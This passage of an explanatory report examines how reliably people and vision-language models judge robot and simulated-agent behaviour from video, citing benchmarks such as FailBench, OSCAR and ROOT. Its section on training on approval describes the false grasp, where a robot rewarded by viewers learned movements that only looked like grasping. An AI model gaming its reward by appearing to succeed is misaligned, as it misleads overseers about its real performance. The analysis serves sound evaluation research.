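where $f$ depends on the lens. Doubling both $x$ and $z$ leaves $u$ unchanged. A hand on the line between the camera and the object therefore covers the object in the picture, whatever the gap between them. If the object is 1 metre away and the hand stops 10 centimetres short of it, the hand looks only 11% larger than it would at the object. A camera at the side would show the full gap.

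Video lacks information about force as well as depth, so a hand that touches an object without pressing on it looks much like one that grips it, at least until the hand moves away. The white lines help only with judging distance.

### Watching an agent and training it on approval

Video can mislead anyone who watches it because it lacks information about depth and force. Training an agent on viewers' approval adds a separate problem. It rewards the agent for whatever looks right, so any movement that fools the viewers becomes more common.

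Suppose that, early in training, a robot makes 1 real grasp and 10 false ones in every 1,000 attempts, because a false grasp takes less precision. If viewers approve of both, training reinforces the false grasp ten times as often. A robot rewarded instead for how high the object rises gets no reward for a false grasp. If 1% of its attempts still happen to be false grasps that look successful, a viewer will overestimate its success rate by only one percentage point.

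The Hoppers, Swimmers and humanoids in the earlier cases are like the second robot. They trained on rewards from the simulator, so they gained nothing by looking stable on video. A viewer may still misjudge them, but they did not learn to mislead viewers. The false grasp is therefore a reason to look from more than one angle, but it doesn't justify distrusting all video inspection.

This separation can break down when researchers watch videos, revise the reward and train again. Picking the best-looking of 100 agents also favours agents that look better than they are. This selection pressure is much weaker than the pressure in training, where the agent gets feedback at every step, but it grows with the number of agents and revisions.

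An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour without fooling viewers, because it maximises the network's prediction of their approval and not the approval itself. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, agents playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys. The network had no comparisons from that kind of play. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training. Continued feedback would not stop the false grasp, because viewers would keep approving it.

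### A model that rewards poses

Researchers have since replaced human viewers with vision-language models, which process images or video together with text. An early example is Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They used CLIP, which turns a picture and a sentence into two lists of numbers, $p$ and $q$, that are similar if the sentence fits the picture. The reward was

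$$r = \frac{p \cdot q}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}$$

MuJoCo's Humanoid learned from this reward to hold a pose described by a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the researchers then labelled 100 episodes for each of eight poses, counting an episode as a success if the body held the pose for at least half the time.

The success rate was 100% for five poses, including kneeling and the splits. It was 64% for hands on hips and 0% for crossed arms and for standing on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not tell the arm poses from ordinary standing. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this body, because its feet are round.

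How the scene looked also mattered, even though the body and the physics stayed the same. With the original colours and camera, the agent knelt in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera pointing slightly downwards raised it to 100%.

Like the grasping robot, these agents trained on a viewer's approval, but the human labels show no sign of deception in the five successful poses. Poses may be easier to judge, since a picture shows most of what defines a pose, while a grasp depends on contact. The labels are also a limited check, because they come from one person who knew what the agent was supposed to do.

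### A model that criticises everything

In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V to find faults in videos of household tasks that were completed in an undesirable way, such as handing someone scissors points first. They collected 175 videos and built 114 test cases from them, each with flawed and good examples. A person with a grabber tool performed most of the tasks in place of a robot. The model saw at most 30 frames per video.

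On flawed videos, GPT-4V found 69% of the faults that people had marked (recall), and 62% of its criticisms were valid (precision). It also criticised nearly every good video, finding no fault in only 7 of 114.

The most common error was describing something that had not happened. Guan and colleagues counted 116 such errors in 262 criticisms. The model also sometimes gave the wrong cause for a real fault, and in two cases it criticised something harmless.

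The model could apparently judge what counts as a fault but had trouble detecting one in video. GPT-4 found and explained the fault in 110 of 114 cases when given human-written descriptions of the flawed videos. When people told GPT-4V which of the events it had described were not in the video, its precision rose to 98%, but its recall fell to 63%.

GPT-4V did much better when comparing two videos, picking the good one over the flawed one in 96% of cases. But when both were good or both were flawed, it always reported a difference that wasn't there. This is a serious weakness when judging agents with equal returns, because there may be no difference to find.

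The robot-arm evaluation by Wang and colleagues carries a similar risk, because its vision-language model has to pick a winner in every pair. The model describes each video's smoothness, progress and visible contact, then compares the descriptions. Wang and colleagues hide the policies' names, randomise the order of the videos, and combine many comparisons using the preference formula used to train the backflip. If the model reports random differences that aren't there, two equal policies will each win about half the time. But if its choices consistently favour some irrelevant feature, more comparisons will make the wrong answer look more certain.

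### How often newer models recognise a failure

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell if a robot arm had succeeded at its task. The test used 2,197 recorded attempts, 600 of them simulated, from 14 sources. The correct answers were the sources' own labels, some from human operators and others from the simulator.

*FailBench* scores the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, as does always giving the same answer. Plain accuracy can be misleading when most attempts have the same outcome. One specialised model had a published accuracy of 81% on a test in which 80% of the attempts were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored 80%. Given 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source in *FailBench*, the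 model labelled all the failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the successes as failures.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, so it was wrong about one time in four. The models did well when they could judge the outcome by seeing which object had moved. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on precise contact.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the written reasoning of Gemma 4 31B, which scored 0.75. They followed no fixed procedure, so their examples show what kinds of error occur but not how often:

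- **Contact:** A gripper failed to close on some grapes. In one camera view, it seemed to hold them, while two other views showed them still on the table. The model had all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded.
- **Timing:** The model called a bolt inserted when the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it only halfway.
- **Invented evidence:** A robot dropped an apple before reaching a bowl, and the model reported seeing the apple in the bowl.

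The grapes example resembles the false grasp of 2017, except that this robot did not train on the model's judgments. It also shows that extra cameras help only if the viewer compares their views.

Gemma tended to label ambiguous cases as successes. GPT-5 made the opposite error in *OSCAR* (2026), which tested it on 100 real robot clips, half of them successes. Given 32 frames per clip, GPT-5 correctly labelled 45 of 50 failures but only 33 of 50 successes, matching the human labels 78% of the time.

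People don't always agree with each other either. In *RoboGaze* (2026), trained annotators judged whether AI-generated robot videos contained a failure. Their agreement was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5's 78% on a balanced set corresponds to a kappa of 0.56. The comparison is rough because the videos were different, but it suggests that GPT-5 agreed with people less than people agree with each other.

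### A trot that scored 4.61 out of 5

Task success is usually a yes-or-no question, but comparing gaits requires noticing small differences in motion. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) tested this on several simulated bodies, including Hopper, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Unitree Go2.

They compared six methods that use language models to design or learn rewards from a written description of a movement. Three vision-language models then rated the resulting agents from 1 to 5 on posture and on limb coordination, using views from the left, the right and above, along with simulator data on falls.

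For the Go2's trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together, a program also computed an accuracy from the simulator's data. The program multiplied scores for staying up, matching the commanded speed, moving the correct legs together, and smoothness.

| Method | Judges' rating for the trot | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% |
| CARD | 4.67 | 79.5% |
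| Language2Reward | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| Text2Reward | 4.50 | 78.1% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |

The judges gave nearly the same rating to an agent with 9.8% accuracy and one with 86.8%. With three judges, two questions and three episodes, each rating should be an average of 18 numbers. The difference between 4.67 and 4.61 would then equal one point from one judge on one question in one episode.

The accuracy is a product, so a low value doesn't show what went wrong. An agent that moves the right legs together but at the wrong speed would also score poorly. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that ratings from vision-language models cannot establish on their own that coordination is correct.

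The judges overrated LAPP at 3.94, and training on approval doesn't explain why. LAPP learns from a language model's preferences, but that model is given recorded states and actions, not video, so the agent had no incentive to look right in video.

The judges also missed a large difference in speed. The HalfCheetah task was to run as fast as possible, and the program scored it by average speed multiplied by survival. Agents from LAPP scored 3.42 and agents from ROOT scored 6.99, but the judges rated both 4.33, partly because the rating questions cover posture and coordination but not speed.

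On Hopper, the program scored two agents almost equally, Text2Reward's at 0.73 and Language2Reward's at 0.75, but the judges rated them 1.33 and 2.11. Both ratings are poor, so the difference doesn't show that the judges could distinguish two good gaits.

People compared videos of three other gaits and, excluding ties, preferred ROOT's agents in 51% to 63% of comparisons. On two of these gaits, both for Ant, other methods matched the intended pattern of foot contacts more closely, so human preferences can also differ from rankings based on foot contacts.

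### Many more episodes, judged from the same pictures

Speed and cost are the clearest advantages of automatic judges. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a model on about 52,600 records of robot episodes to recognise success from ten frames. The model takes 0.26 seconds per episode and costs about $0.19 per 1,000 judgments, not counting video processing. At that rate, judging 200 episodes for each of ten seeds would take under nine minutes and cost about 40 cents. A person would need more than eight hours to watch that many Humanoid episodes.

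RoboJev reached 95% balanced accuracy on 268 episodes it had not seen in training, all from the same model of robot arm. It might do much worse on a different robot. In *FailBench*, all five specialised models scored lower on average than the general models they were built from.

A model can also apply the same written criteria to every episode without getting tired. But the standard it applies depends on which model is used and its settings. On 30 failed kitchen tasks in *FailBench*, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 failures in one test and 17 in another with more deterministic settings.

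Watching more episodes doesn't remove a judge's errors. If an agent's true success rate is $p$, the share of its episodes that a judge calls successful is

$$q = ap + (1-b)(1-p)$$

where $a$ is the share of successes the judge recognises and $b$ is the share of failures it recognises. With GPT-5's values of 0.66 and 0.90, agents that succeed 40% and 60% of the time would appear to succeed 32% and 44% of the time. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 11. Researchers can solve the formula for $p$ to correct this, provided that the judge makes the same errors on both agents. If one agent drops objects in plain sight and the other fails to close its gripper, it probably doesn't, so people should check some episodes of each.

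Like human viewers, vision-language models also depend on the camera angle and can miss an important detail that fills only a small part of the picture. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised Gemini's balanced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. It corrected 223 judgments but made 160 correct ones wrong.

Liu and colleagues' program scores humanoids from the simulator's record of joint positions, speeds and contact forces instead of video. It agreed with the human experts in 91% of comparisons, while joint error agreed with them in 80%. Removing the contact data lowered its performance most on movements close to the ground. However, the program learned from the choices of people who watched videos, so it may have learned to overlook problems they couldn't see.

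Frame rate is another shared limit. Even with 32 frames from a 15-second episode, a fall can happen between two frames, as in the HumanoidStandup strips. Liu and colleagues' program agreed with people more often as the recordings it could use grew from one second to five, because sliding feet and slow drift take time to show.

Finally, the wording of a question can influence both people and models. Christiano and colleagues told people to prefer Ants that stood upright, which made the feedback more useful for training. The judges in *ROOT* were told which gait to expect and to accept "a reasonable approximation", which may have made them lenient. An easy test is to show them the same trotting robot with a description of a pace, in which the legs on the same side move together. If the rating for coordination stays high, the judges are relying more on the description than on how the legs move.
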